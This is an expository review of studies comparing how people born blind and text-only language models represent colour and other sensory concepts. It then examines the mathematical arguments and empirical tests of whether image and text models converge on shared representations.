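Most of these studies used words, which may hide differences in knowledge that is hard to put into words. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) therefore gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey each of a series of words with silent gestures. The words named animals, objects people handle (such as spoons) and objects they don't (such as bridges).

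Blind people produced gestures for fewer animals and fewer objects that people don't handle than sighted people did, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many handled objects they could convey. Blind people were much less likely to trace an object's outline in the air or act out an animal's movements. For "spoon", sighted people pretended to eat, whereas blind people often formed the hollow of the spoon with their hands.

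The lack of tracing is hard to interpret, because blind people also traced fewer outlines of things they handle, whose shapes they know by touch. People draw in the air to show something to a viewer, and those who have never seen anyone do it may not think of doing it. Some of the difference may therefore come from how people gesture rather than from their concepts.

The participants then listed typical features of the same things in writing. The lists overlapped widely, but blind people mentioned animals' colours less often than sighted people did, and animals' sounds and objects' shapes more often. Sighted people named specific colours, such as a yellow lion, while blind people said only that something was colourful. Blind people mentioned shape more often even for large objects, although they traced fewer outlines of them. Mamus and colleagues suggest that knowing the name for a shape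 may differ from knowing its contours.

In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense, on a scale from 0 to 5. The groups' average ratings for vision did not differ significantly (4.09 for blind and 4.36 for sighted participants). Blind participants gave higher ratings for touch (3.35 compared with 2.74), except for animals, most of which participants in both groups had probably never touched.

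Blind and sighted people gave similar average ratings for vision but disagreed somewhat about individual words. Across the 100 words, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell, but only at 0.55 for vision. Blind people rated perfume as less visual, and kerosene as more visual, than sighted people did. Speed and colleagues also asked how "people" experience things, not how "you" do, so the vision ratings measure what blind people know about other people's experience and are weak evidence about what their own concepts contain.

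### Two codes for colour

A sighted person could know that a banana is yellow by remembering how one looks or by remembering the fact. In 2020 Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues looked for both kinds of knowledge by scanning the brains of blind and sighted people. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether fruits and vegetables with similar colours produced similar patterns of brain activity.

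In part of the left anterior temporal lobe, the patterns reflected colour similarity in both sighted people and people born blind. In a visual area that processes colour, they did so only in sighted people. Wang and colleagues concluded that the brain has at least two codes for this knowledge. Both groups have a code that comes from language and reasoning, and sighted people also have one that comes from seeing. The shared code lies in the same lobe as the proposed hub for concepts, while the visual code looks like one of its spokes.

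The blind group must have acquired the shared code without seeing colours, but sighted people may have acquired it through sight. An area that stores facts in an abstract form could receive them from speech in one person and from sight in another. The experiment is good evidence for a code that does not depend on vision, but weaker evidence about how sighted people acquire it.

It is also unclear how much sighted people rely on the visual code. In *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau (2026) cite a study in which blind and sighted people answered questions about colour equally quickly, though sighted people used visual areas more. But in 2007, Andrew Connolly and colleagues found that when sighted people judged how similar fruits and vegetables were, their judgements reflected colour even though nobody had asked them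 to consider it. Blind people's judgements did not, even when they could name the colours correctly. Perhaps they used this knowledge differently because they lacked the visual code.

If blind people can learn about colour only through language, it might be as abstract for them as freedom or justice. Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues tested this in 2018 by scanning people born blind as they heard words for things they can hear and feel ("rain"), things only sighted people can perceive ("rainbow"), and things nobody can perceive with the senses ("freedom").

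In people born blind, one part of the left anterior temporal lobe responded more to "rainbow" and "freedom" than to "rain", so it seemed to process "rainbow" as an abstract concept. Other parts of the same lobe responded more to "freedom" than to "rainbow", which suggests that they distinguish objects from ideas. A blind person's concept of a rainbow therefore appears to be partly like an abstract concept and partly like the concept of a physical thing.

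### What models learn from text

A language model trained only on text can reproduce much of how people arrange colours and sounds. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge from written descriptions how similar colours, pitches, tastes and other sensory stimuli were. The answers correlated with people's judgements in all six sets of stimuli. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie near each other.

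Models can also link colours to particular concepts. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) asked GPT-4 how strongly each of 71 colours went with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". The human raters had seen patches of colour, but GPT-4 received only the six-character codes web pages use for colours. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 on average, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. The ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93.

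Mukherjee and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how a model could learn this from text. The code of a web page specifies exact colours, often near words that describe what the page shows. Text from the internet therefore contains measurements of colour as well as people's descriptions of it, and a blind person gets nothing comparable to those measurements from listening to conversation.

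Hauptman and colleagues also asked GPT-4 their questions about colourful objects. Like the human participants, it gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individual blind and sighted participants, lower than the correlations between the human groups. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because the average of 40 sighted people is a steadier standard than one model's answers.

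GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) on the differences within pairs, but not significantly with sighted people (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues take the overall pattern to mean that people and models learn about colour from language in partly different ways. But the blind group agreed with GPT-4 at least as well as with sighted people, as one would expect if language were the main source of colour knowledge for both blind people and GPT-4.

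GPT-4 may not be a text-only model. Hauptman and colleagues say the version they used was trained only on text, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues describe GPT-4 as multimodal. If its training included images, its answers do not show how much a model can learn from text alone.

Language models agree with people about colours and pitches, but they don't agree equally well about every aspect of a concept. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared the ratings that people and language models gave to about 4,400 words. The models matched people best on features that have little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant something is, less well on sensory features, and worst on those related to movement, such as how much a person uses their hands or feet with the thing. This may be because people write about what they think of a chair more often than about how their legs bend when they sit in it.

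### What adding images changed

Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training matched people better on features related to vision. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from visual training on 1,400 multiple-choice questions they wrote about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. All the questions were in words, so models without visual training could answer them too.

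In four cases, Yang and colleagues compared a language model with a version of it that developers had trained further on images. The visual version scored higher each time, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. That model is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

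Many of the visual questions required spatial reasoning, such as working out which way the opening of a 7 would face after a 45-degree turn. A model could represent how a 7 looks accurately and still fail to rotate it. Xu's test used ratings of individual words, so both findings could be right if images improve what models represent about appearance but only slightly improve their ability to reason about it.

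A second test by Yang and colleagues suggests that the timing of visual training may matter. It measured whether a model's vector for a sensory word was closer to that of a synonym than to that of an antonym, such as whether "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". CLIP, which learned images and captions together from the start, scored 75% on visual words, the highest of the models tested. Adding images to existing language models gave no consistent benefit. But CLIP also differs from the other models in its design and training data, so its better score may have other causes.

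### Agreement inherited through language

When a blind person agrees with a sighted person, they may have worked out the same thing from different evidence, or the blind person may have learned it from what sighted people say. Speed and colleagues cite evidence that blind children hear much the same language at home as sighted children, including visual words. Blind and sighted people also have the same kind of body and the same hearing, touch, taste and smell, so their evidence about the world overlaps.

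Colour is therefore a much better test of what language can teach than of independent convergence. Touch and hearing provide almost no information about colour, so a blind person who knows that red is close to orange almost certainly learned it, directly or indirectly, from people who can see. Shape is a better test of convergence because a person can learn it by touch. But a blind person who knows the shape of a giraffe may still have learned it mostly from language. Held's experiment with newly sighted children avoided this problem by using toy blocks, because matching a felt block to a seen one did not depend on anything people had told the children about it.

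Blind people can reason from what they learn through language, as well as repeat it. If they learned colours by rote, they should know that bananas are yellow but struggle to explain why stop signs all look alike. Kim, Hauptman and colleagues found the reverse. Blind people used what they had learned about animals, objects and human purposes to work out facts about appearance that nobody need have told them. This is good evidence that blind and sighted people share a theory of how appearance works, although blind people learned much of what they base it on through a language both groups speak.

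The language confound is stronger for text-only models than for blind people, since sighted people wrote nearly all the models' training text. Marjieh's group found that GPT-4 reproduced differences between how English and Russian speakers name colours. If GPT-4 had discovered the structure of colour independently, we would not expect it to divide colours differently in each language, so its answers evidently follow the habits of the people who wrote its training data.

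The comparison between people born blind and text-only models holds best for colour. Neither has seen a colour, and both learned about colours from what sighted people said or wrote. If both represent red as similar to orange, then sight is not necessary for learning that similarity.

The comparison between people born blind and text-only models fails for almost everything about a concept except how it looks. A blind person has handled cups, heard dogs and walked around rooms, so words like "round", "heavy" and "far" connect to experiences that a text-only model has never had. So a blind person's success at describing a cup is no evidence that a model could learn the same from text, and a model's failure at such a task doesn't mean that a blind person would struggle with it.

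Models and blind people also tend to make different mistakes about colour. Large models have read so much that they can give the colours of obscure animals. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 calls aardvarks brown and axolotls pink. Half of the blind participants did not say that bananas are yellow, but they could reason about why objects have particular colours. It is still unclear whether models reason this way or draw on the many explanations they have read. Smaller models sometimes say that bananas are green, apparently because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Blind people do not seem to make that mistake, perhaps because they understand why a speaker would mention that a banana is green.

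## Mathematical arguments for and against convergence

A text-only model may arrange colours as people do because it has copied sighted writers. Text and images also come from the same world, in which some things occur together more often than others, and a model might learn that pattern from either. Huh and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical argument.

### From co-occurrence to shared geometry

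In one mathematical argument, the world is a sequence of events. Each modality represents an event in its own way, for example as a picture or a sentence. This representation must determine the event, so no two events may look the same in pictures or have the same description in text.

The learner is contrastive. It receives pairs of observations, some from moments close together and others from random moments, and has to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It assigns each observation an embedding and uses the inner product of two embeddings as their similarity. With enough data, the best similarity for observations $a$ and $b$ is

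$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of $a$ and $b$, $P(a)$ is how common $a$ is overall, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often.

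A second modality only relabels the events, because each observation determines its event. The sentences for two events occur together as often as the pictures of them do, so both learners learn the same similarities. The constant $c$ may differ between the learners, but it cancels out of the distances, so their representations have the same geometry.

Huh and colleagues therefore expect a newly sighted person to fail Molyneux's test at first but to pass it after a little visual experience.

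The derivation applies to an ideal learner with unlimited data, but Huh and colleagues also give informal reasons why real models might approach that ideal. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and trained networks tend to favour simple solutions. These reasons are plausible for general-purpose models, but Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons do not apply to a system built for one narrow task.

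### Four toys

In this invented world there are four scenes: a red ball, a blue ball, a red cube and a blue cube. The toys come in sets of one colour, so red toys tend to appear near other red toys. Out of 64 pairs of nearby moments, the scenes pair up like this:

| | red ball | blue ball | red cube | blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| blue ball | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| red cube | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
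| blue cube | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Every scene is equally common, so each cell would contain 4 by chance alone. The red ball pairs with itself twice that often, so its pointwise mutual information with itself is $\log_2 2=1$. The value is $\log_2 1=0$ with the red cube and $\log_2 \tfrac12=-1$ with either blue toy.

A learner can match these values exactly with three numbers per scene: (0.87, 0.5, 0.5) for the red ball, (−0.87, 0.5, −0.5) for the blue ball, (0.87, −0.5, −0.5) for the red cube and (−0.87, −0.5, 0.5) for the blue cube. Apart from rounding, every inner product equals the pointwise mutual information plus 0.25. Some tables of similarities have no such solution. Huh and colleagues prove that one exists if the world is "smooth enough", but their condition is stricter than necessary, since this world has a solution without meeting it.

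A camera and a writer who always mentions both colour and shape would produce the same table. Touch conveys shape but not colour, so a learner that only touches the toys has two observations, "ball" and "cube". Adding up the cells gives 20 ball–ball pairs, 20 cube–cube pairs and 12 of each mixed kind, where chance would give 16. The similarities to the red ball change as follows:

| Similarity of the red ball to | Sight or full description | Touch |
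|---|---|---|
| itself | 1 | 0.32 |
| the red cube | 0 | −0.42 |
| the blue ball | −1 | 0.32 |
| the blue cube | −1 | −0.42 |

Touch not only removes the distinction between colours but also changes each toy's nearest neighbour. The red ball's nearest neighbour is the red cube by sight but the blue ball by touch. The same happens to every other toy, so the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ is 0. Both learners separate balls from cubes, but the score does not capture this similarity.

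When observations lose information, the proof fails, and Huh and colleagues expect the mutual information between the two signals (how much one reveals about the other) to limit alignment. In the toy world this is one bit, half of what sight conveys, yet sight and touch agree on no nearest neighbours. If the toys came in sets of one shape instead, swapping the 4s and 2s in the first table, the mutual information would be the same but sight and touch would agree on every nearest neighbour. Shared information may limit alignment, but how much of it is reflected in the geometry depends on whether the property that one sense misses governs what occurs together.

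Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real colours. They counted how often colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used pointwise mutual information to measure how similar the colours were. They then compared the resulting layout with language models' embeddings of 20 colour words. Both layouts roughly resembled the arrangement of colours in human perception. The pixel result is stronger evidence than the word result, because the photographs contained no human judgements of which colours are alike.

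Real text also departs from the idealised world because writers don't mention things at the same rate as a camera records them. If they mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual, the text and image learners have different tables of frequencies to match, even if every sentence fully specifies the scene it describes.

### A theorem about pairs

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) makes these pairs central to the theory. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by giving the two members of a training pair (its "views") similar embeddings. It could do this by giving every input the same embedding, so a second part of the objective keeps the embeddings spread out. In the simplest version, called whitening, each number in the embedding must average 0, have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with the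 others.

Suppose researchers train one encoder on images and another on text. The theorem states that the two agree up to a rotation or reflection $Q$, so that $f_{\text{image}}=Q\,f_{\text{text}}$ on every scene, if

- every observation determines the state of the world,
- the pairs in both modalities connect the same states equally often, and
- the objective has only one best solution, apart from rotations and reflections of it.

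The proof starts by rewriting each encoder as a function of the state, which is possible if observations determine states. Both functions then solve the same problem, and by the last condition any two solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the uniqueness condition. Researchers call a representation identifiable if the data and the objective determine it, up to some simple change. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) used identifiability results to show that convergence can emerge when models learn without labels, but they thought it still lacked a precise explanation.

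A whitened JEPA keeps the properties on which its pairs agree most, so its optimal embedding is unique up to rotation only if the weakest correlation it keeps is higher than the strongest one it leaves out. In the toy world, two toys in a nearby pair have the same colour 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.5, and the same shape 62.5% of the time, a correlation of 0.25. With one number per toy, the JEPA must encode colour. With two, it must still encode colour, but the second property is not determined, because shape ties with whether the toy belongs to the group "red ball or blue cube". An image encoder could encode shape and a text encoder that grouping, and both would be optimal without being rotations of each other.

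The size of the gap also matters when the pairs differ between modalities. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the two tables of pair frequencies, scaled by how common each state is, and let $\delta$ be the gap. Balestriero and LeCun prove that

$$\min_{Q}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_1-Qf_2\rVert^2}\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1-K_2\rVert_F .$$

Small differences between the tables have little effect on how well the encoders match if the gap is large, but in the toy world the gap is small. If the text groups toys by shape and the images group them by colour, half the cells in the table change, each by only 2. Yet a text encoder with one number per toy then encodes shape while the image encoder encodes colour, so the two have nothing in common. The bound on the error is 4 here, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1.41.

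### Good views, bad views and the next word

Balestriero and LeCun call two observations of the same scene "good views". For example, one person may caption a photograph "a dog runs on the beach" and another "a puppy plays by the sea". The captions describe the same scene in different words, so an encoder that makes their embeddings similar has to represent the scene.

Bad views are two altered copies of a single observation, such as the same caption with different words hidden. They share the wording as well as the scene, so the encoder may use part of its embedding to represent the wording, which has no counterpart in images. If $r$ of the embedding's $k$ numbers represent wording, the squared error between the text and image embeddings after the best rotation is at least $2r$, compared with $2k$ for unrelated encoders.

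Next-token prediction, the usual training objective of language models, has a similar form. If $h$ is the vector for the text so far, $w_v$ the vector for a possible next token $v$, and $y$ the token that actually follows, the loss is

$$-\langle h,w_y\rangle+\log\sum_{v}e^{\langle h,w_v\rangle}.$$

The first term pulls the text towards its continuation, and the second stops it from being close to every token at once. The text and its continuation come from the same document, so they share an author's style as well as a subject. Texts that precede the same token also end up near each other. A rare token may link two descriptions of similar scenes, but a common one like "the" links texts about anything. On this account, a language model can link descriptions of the same scene only through a huge number of these weak connections.

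Balestriero and LeCun treat this as a prediction to test, because the theorem doesn't strictly apply to next-token prediction, whose best solutions can differ by any invertible linear map, not just a rotation.

### Testing the views

Their first test used 29,000 photographs with five captions each. They trained three text encoders of the same design, one with good views, one with bad views and one with next-token prediction, and compared each with a separately trained image encoder. The scores for ten nearest neighbours were 0.062, 0.047 and 0.042 respectively, against 0.010 by chance. When they gave the next-token model two captions of the same picture at a time, its score rose only to 0.043. The difference therefore came from how training used the caption pairs, not just from having them.

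The theory also explains only part of the remaining mismatch. Balestriero and LeCun estimated how much of each text embedding depended on the scene and how much on the caption's wording. When they compared the text encoders with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, the effect of wording guaranteed an error of at least 12.6 for the good-view encoder. The measured error was 33.5, compared with 64 expected for unrelated encoders.

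In a larger test, they trained encoders with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images, then scored them against DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia images that Huh and colleagues used.

| Text model | Neighbour score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| 109M encoder, good views | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |
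| 109M encoder, next-token prediction | 0.111 |
| 109M encoder, bad views | 0.088 |

The good-view score is an average over three training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, scored only 0.121, but the average of all four is still 0.168. The large language models in the table are about two years old.

The comparison with Qwen is less fair than it looks because an image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each web image. The captioner's vision component came from CLIP, so these texts carried information from a system trained on images and captions together. Balestriero and LeCun used a smaller encoder to check how much this mattered. Good views scored 0.107 with the captioner's texts but 0.060 when the second view was a language model's paraphrase of the original web text. Bad views of the web text scored 0.055.

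The comparison among the three 109M encoders is safer because they were given the same texts, but the benefit of good views varies with the text. In a test on the texts of 50 million images, good views raised the score from 0.063 to 0.125 when web text and machine-written captions were mixed, but only from 0.092 to 0.096 with machine-written captions alone. Perhaps captions written by one machine vary so little in style that bad views give an encoder few differences in wording to pick up.

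Balestriero and LeCun also report that training with good views takes 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction. Their good-view encoder scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and their next-token encoder scored 0.111 after 900 million. But they did not score earlier versions of the next-token encoder, which might have reached that level sooner. Each good-view sample also contains three texts, so the good-view encoder used only 14 times less text. In a cleaner comparison, a smaller encoder trained on 21.6 million samples scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-token prediction.

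### When the pairs are too good

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the theorem breaks down for the pairs that motivate it. If both views always show the same state, they agree on every property of it, so the training objective doesn't favour encoding one property over another. In the toy world, an image encoder with one number per toy could record only colour and a text encoder only shape. Each would optimise its own objective perfectly, but no rotation would map one's representations onto the other's.

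Li calculates that with 60 states and embeddings of eight numbers, the best solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, while the rotations of any one solution form a space of only 28. This gap disappears only when the embedding is large enough to hold every property that distinguishes the states.

Li argues that the theorem is vacuous if good views are two observations of one scene, as Balestriero and LeCun introduce them, because the uniqueness condition then can't hold. Li doesn't claim that the theorem is false. Its formal version allows pairs that connect different but related states, such as the red ball and the red cube, and the correlations can then differ. The toy example supports the objection, because an encoder only learns that two scenes are similar if something connects them.

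Real captions are vaguer than the theorem assumes, which may be why the experiments worked. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, so captions link similar scenes. Li shows that losing information in this way can make the best solution unique again within one modality. But images and text lose different information, so nothing guarantees that their solutions match. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment, but doubts the 42-fold figure because it comes from a single checkpoint and unlike samples.

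Training might also lead networks to one particular solution when many satisfy the objective equally well. In 2025 Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang proved that deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small random steps, learn the same representation up to a rotation, even though most of the best solutions have representations that don't match. IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, attributes this to an effect like the growth of entropy in physics and calls the Platonic hypothesis "a theorem". This overstates the result, because linear networks are much simpler than the models the hypothesis is about.

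*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) addresses a different gap, which is that the encoders in the experiments did not use whitening. Their objective instead pushed the embeddings towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Xu proves that this objective can favour an encoder that keeps the wording, even when all its views are good. With two scenes, an encoder that ignores wording produces only two points, which fit a Gaussian poorly. An encoder that splits each scene by wording can place four points at −1.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 1.3. The better fit outweighs the penalty for separating two views of one scene.

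Xu designed these worlds to produce the failure, and in a 512-dimensional example the proof shows only that wording accounts for at least 0.015% of the embedding's variance. The result disproves a general guarantee but does not show that the effect is large in practice. Balestriero and LeCun had already noted that they prove uniqueness only for whitening, and that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

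Xu also shows why a language model might benefit from keeping information about wording. In a small task where the next token depended on both scene and wording, a whitened JEPA matched the scene better than a next-token model did, but predicted the token much worse (a loss of 0.674 against 0.387). When the token depended on the scene alone, the JEPA did slightly better. Next-token prediction may be an inefficient way to align text with images partly because it also has to capture wording.

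### Sharing only the upper levels

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that data have a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and surface details such as vocabulary at the bottom. In this hierarchy, two languages share the upper levels and differ in the lower ones.

They tested this with two artificial languages. A sentence starts as one symbol, which expands into two. Each of those expands again, and this repeats until the bottom level gives the words. Both languages use the same rules for the upper expansions and different rules for the lower ones, so a sentence and its translation have the same symbols at the upper levels.

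The best way to predict the next word is to work up from the words to the abstract symbols and then back down to a word. If a network's successive layers carry out these steps, its early and late layers should be specific to a language and its middle layers most similar across languages. The middle layers should never match perfectly, because they also have to carry the surface details needed to produce the next word. Small transformers trained on the artificial languages behaved this way, including pairs of models that had each learned only one language. Similarity increased with more training data and with more shared levels.

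A single model could represent shared content with similar geometry in two languages without storing it in the same directions for both. Doshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read an abstract symbol from the model's response to one language, then applied it to the other. The classifier worked on the second language only if the training data included enough sentences that mixed the languages. Without them, more data made the geometries more alike but did not make the classifier transfer.

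The theory also makes a new prediction about real models. If middle layers mix new abstract content with surface details from earlier layers, then after subtracting whatever the previous layer can linearly predict, what remains should be more similar across each pair of inputs. This was true in most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B for English paired with Romanian and with Polish, which is good evidence for the theory in languages. Doshi and colleagues expect the same for images and captions but didn't test them, and a picture and its caption may share less than a sentence and its translation.

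### Predictions that separate the accounts

Larger language models could align better with vision models under all three accounts, so that trend isn't enough to distinguish them. More informative tests would change the pairs, the amount of data or the layer while holding the rest fixed.

If models converge regardless of their objective, the advantage of good views should shrink as next-token models grow. Huh and colleagues allow methods to differ in efficiency, so the gap at 109 million parameters doesn't refute them, but a gap that persisted at much larger scales would. Balestriero and LeCun's theory instead implies that alignment depends on whether the pairs match across modalities, even when both sets are bad. One of their results fits this. DINOv2, which was trained on crops of single images, aligned more closely with an image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on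 different frames of a video (0.132), although the frames count as better views.

The hierarchical theory predicts that a next-token model's raw similarity to a vision model will level off below what their shared information would allow, because the next-token model can't discard surface details. Subtracting the predictable part of each layer should then raise the similarity between images and captions, as it did between languages. The other two theories make no predictions about individual layers. Huh and colleagues' score would hide the pattern because it takes the best match over all pairs of layers.

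## How similar are models trained separately on images and on text

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each pair of models using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k=10$. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with the language models.

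The scores were low. The highest was about 0.16, so the two models shared on average 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 of a neighbour, so the score was about sixteen times the chance level but only a sixth of the maximum. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between the score and the maximum was noise or a real difference between the models.

CLIP's image encoder, which learned from captions, was more similar to language models than vision models trained without text were. It lost some of this advantage after further training to classify images. Because CLIP's training included text, a model such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone, is a fairer test, and most later studies use it.

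### Scores that rise with model size

Larger models can score higher on similarity even when they have nothing in common. One of the two reasons Gröger and colleagues identified is width, the number of values in each embedding, which raises the baseline CKA of unrelated models. This effect could be large in the original test, where the widest language model had eight times as many values per embedding as there were items in the collection.

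The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. A 32-layer language model and a 24-layer vision model have 768 pairs of layers, each with a chance of a high score, and deeper models have more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance alone would produce. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and again take the best score over all pairs of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score $s$ becomes

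$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

so a perfect match still scores 1 and anything below the threshold scores 0. Suppose that a small language model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.20, while a large one has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.23, so the large model's apparent advantage has disappeared.

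Calibration had a similar effect across 204 pairs of real models. The correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on the best orthogonal map, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. A version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between close neighbours showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues base their Aristotelian claim on these results.

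The correction may have partly caused the loss of the global trend. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the chance level of a maximum over layers also depends on the models. The pair of layers that sets the threshold can differ from the pair that matches best on the real captions, so a few layers with high chance scores can hide a good match elsewhere. In one family of language models, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from each model's features separately. When they instead calibrated fixed layers, halfway through the network or at its end, the trend kept its direction. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

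Huh and colleagues had already found only a weak trend with CKA, so their main evidence still holds after Gröger's correction. But they claimed that models measure distance in increasingly similar ways, and shared neighbours are much too weak as evidence for that claim.

### Fifteen million candidates

To test finer structure, Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery, the collection from which each item's neighbours are drawn, while scoring the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters.

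| Gallery | Nearest neighbour | Ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items from Wikipedia | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million items from the web | 0.001 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 for ten neighbours means about one shared neighbour for every twelve items, which is still thousands of times the chance level. But when Koepke and colleagues looked at examples of matching nearest neighbours in the large galleries, most were near-duplicates they had failed to remove.

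A bigger gallery lets each model find closer matches, but the two models measure closeness differently, so their matches then differ even though both are sensible. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car seen from any angle.

Two models of the same modality agreed much more often than an image model and a text model. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of captions at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35% to 45% of pictures. Enlarging the gallery at most halved same-modality scores, including those for DINOv2 paired with CLIP's image encoder, but it cut the image–text nearest-neighbour score by a factor of about 50. The image–text score also fell when Koepke and colleagues used other models, chose new layers for each gallery or replaced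 the captions with descriptions of about 500 words.

The original test compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, about a hundredth of the gallery. When Koepke and colleagues kept that proportion, comparing 10,000 neighbours in a gallery of a million, the score stayed steady. The trend with language ability also returned, after disappearing with ten neighbours in a million. The original test therefore measured agreement about broad groups of items. Gröger's "local" result reflected the same kind of agreement, because it used the same small gallery.

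Shi and colleagues object that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger gallery. But both groups find that the score depends on the proportion of the gallery counted as neighbours, and that agreement between models is weaker at short distances. The fall is evidence against a shared fine structure, but it does not mean that models are becoming less alike.

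### Several captions for one picture

The original test paired each picture with one caption, even though several captions can describe the same picture and several pictures can fit the same caption. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this one-to-one pairing by adding computer-generated images and captions, with up to about a dozen images per caption or captions per image.

| Score | As images per caption increase | As captions per image increase |
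|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours | falls from 0.119 to 0.012 | falls from 0.110 to 0.008 |
| CKA | stays between 0.63 and 0.66 | stays between 0.47 and 0.50 |
| RSA | stays between 0.56 and 0.59 | stays between 0.37 and 0.40 |

The neighbour score falls because several images share one caption. If a caption has twelve images, the nearest neighbours of each image are mostly the other eleven. The caption appears only once in the text, so its nearest neighbours must be captions of other scenes. Two models could therefore represent exactly the same scenes as similar and still share hardly any neighbours. Since CKA and RSA barely changed, the drop shows a weakness in the neighbour score and reveals little about the models.

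### Recent language models

If stronger language models converge on the same representation as vision models, their alignment with vision models should have kept rising after 2024. Koepke and colleagues repeated Huh's test with the 19 language models from the original study and 36 newer ones. They fitted a line to the original 19 and used it to predict how well the newer models would align with the vision model DINOv2.

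When ability was measured with tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, the line relating ability to alignment with vision predicted the newer models' alignment scores worse than guessing their average would have. Models that outperformed the strongest one in Huh's study did not align better with vision. Newer models that weren't trained to follow instructions also departed from the line, so that training doesn't explain the result. When ability was measured as skill at predicting text or completing everyday scenarios, the trend partly continued for the neighbour score, but not for CKA or RSA.

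The plateau may have causes outside the language models. Koepke and colleagues varied the size of DINOv2 but did not test newer vision models alongside the newer language models. They also used the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. A stronger language model can't recover details missing from its caption, at least not in a single pass through the text. Balestriero and LeCun's small text encoder outscored a model with 72 billion parameters, so the data and training objective can also matter more than size.

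### Longer captions and the remaining gap

Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improve alignment between image and text models. This fits their view that the models can converge only on information that images and text share. If missing information explained the whole gap in alignment, long enough captions should close it.

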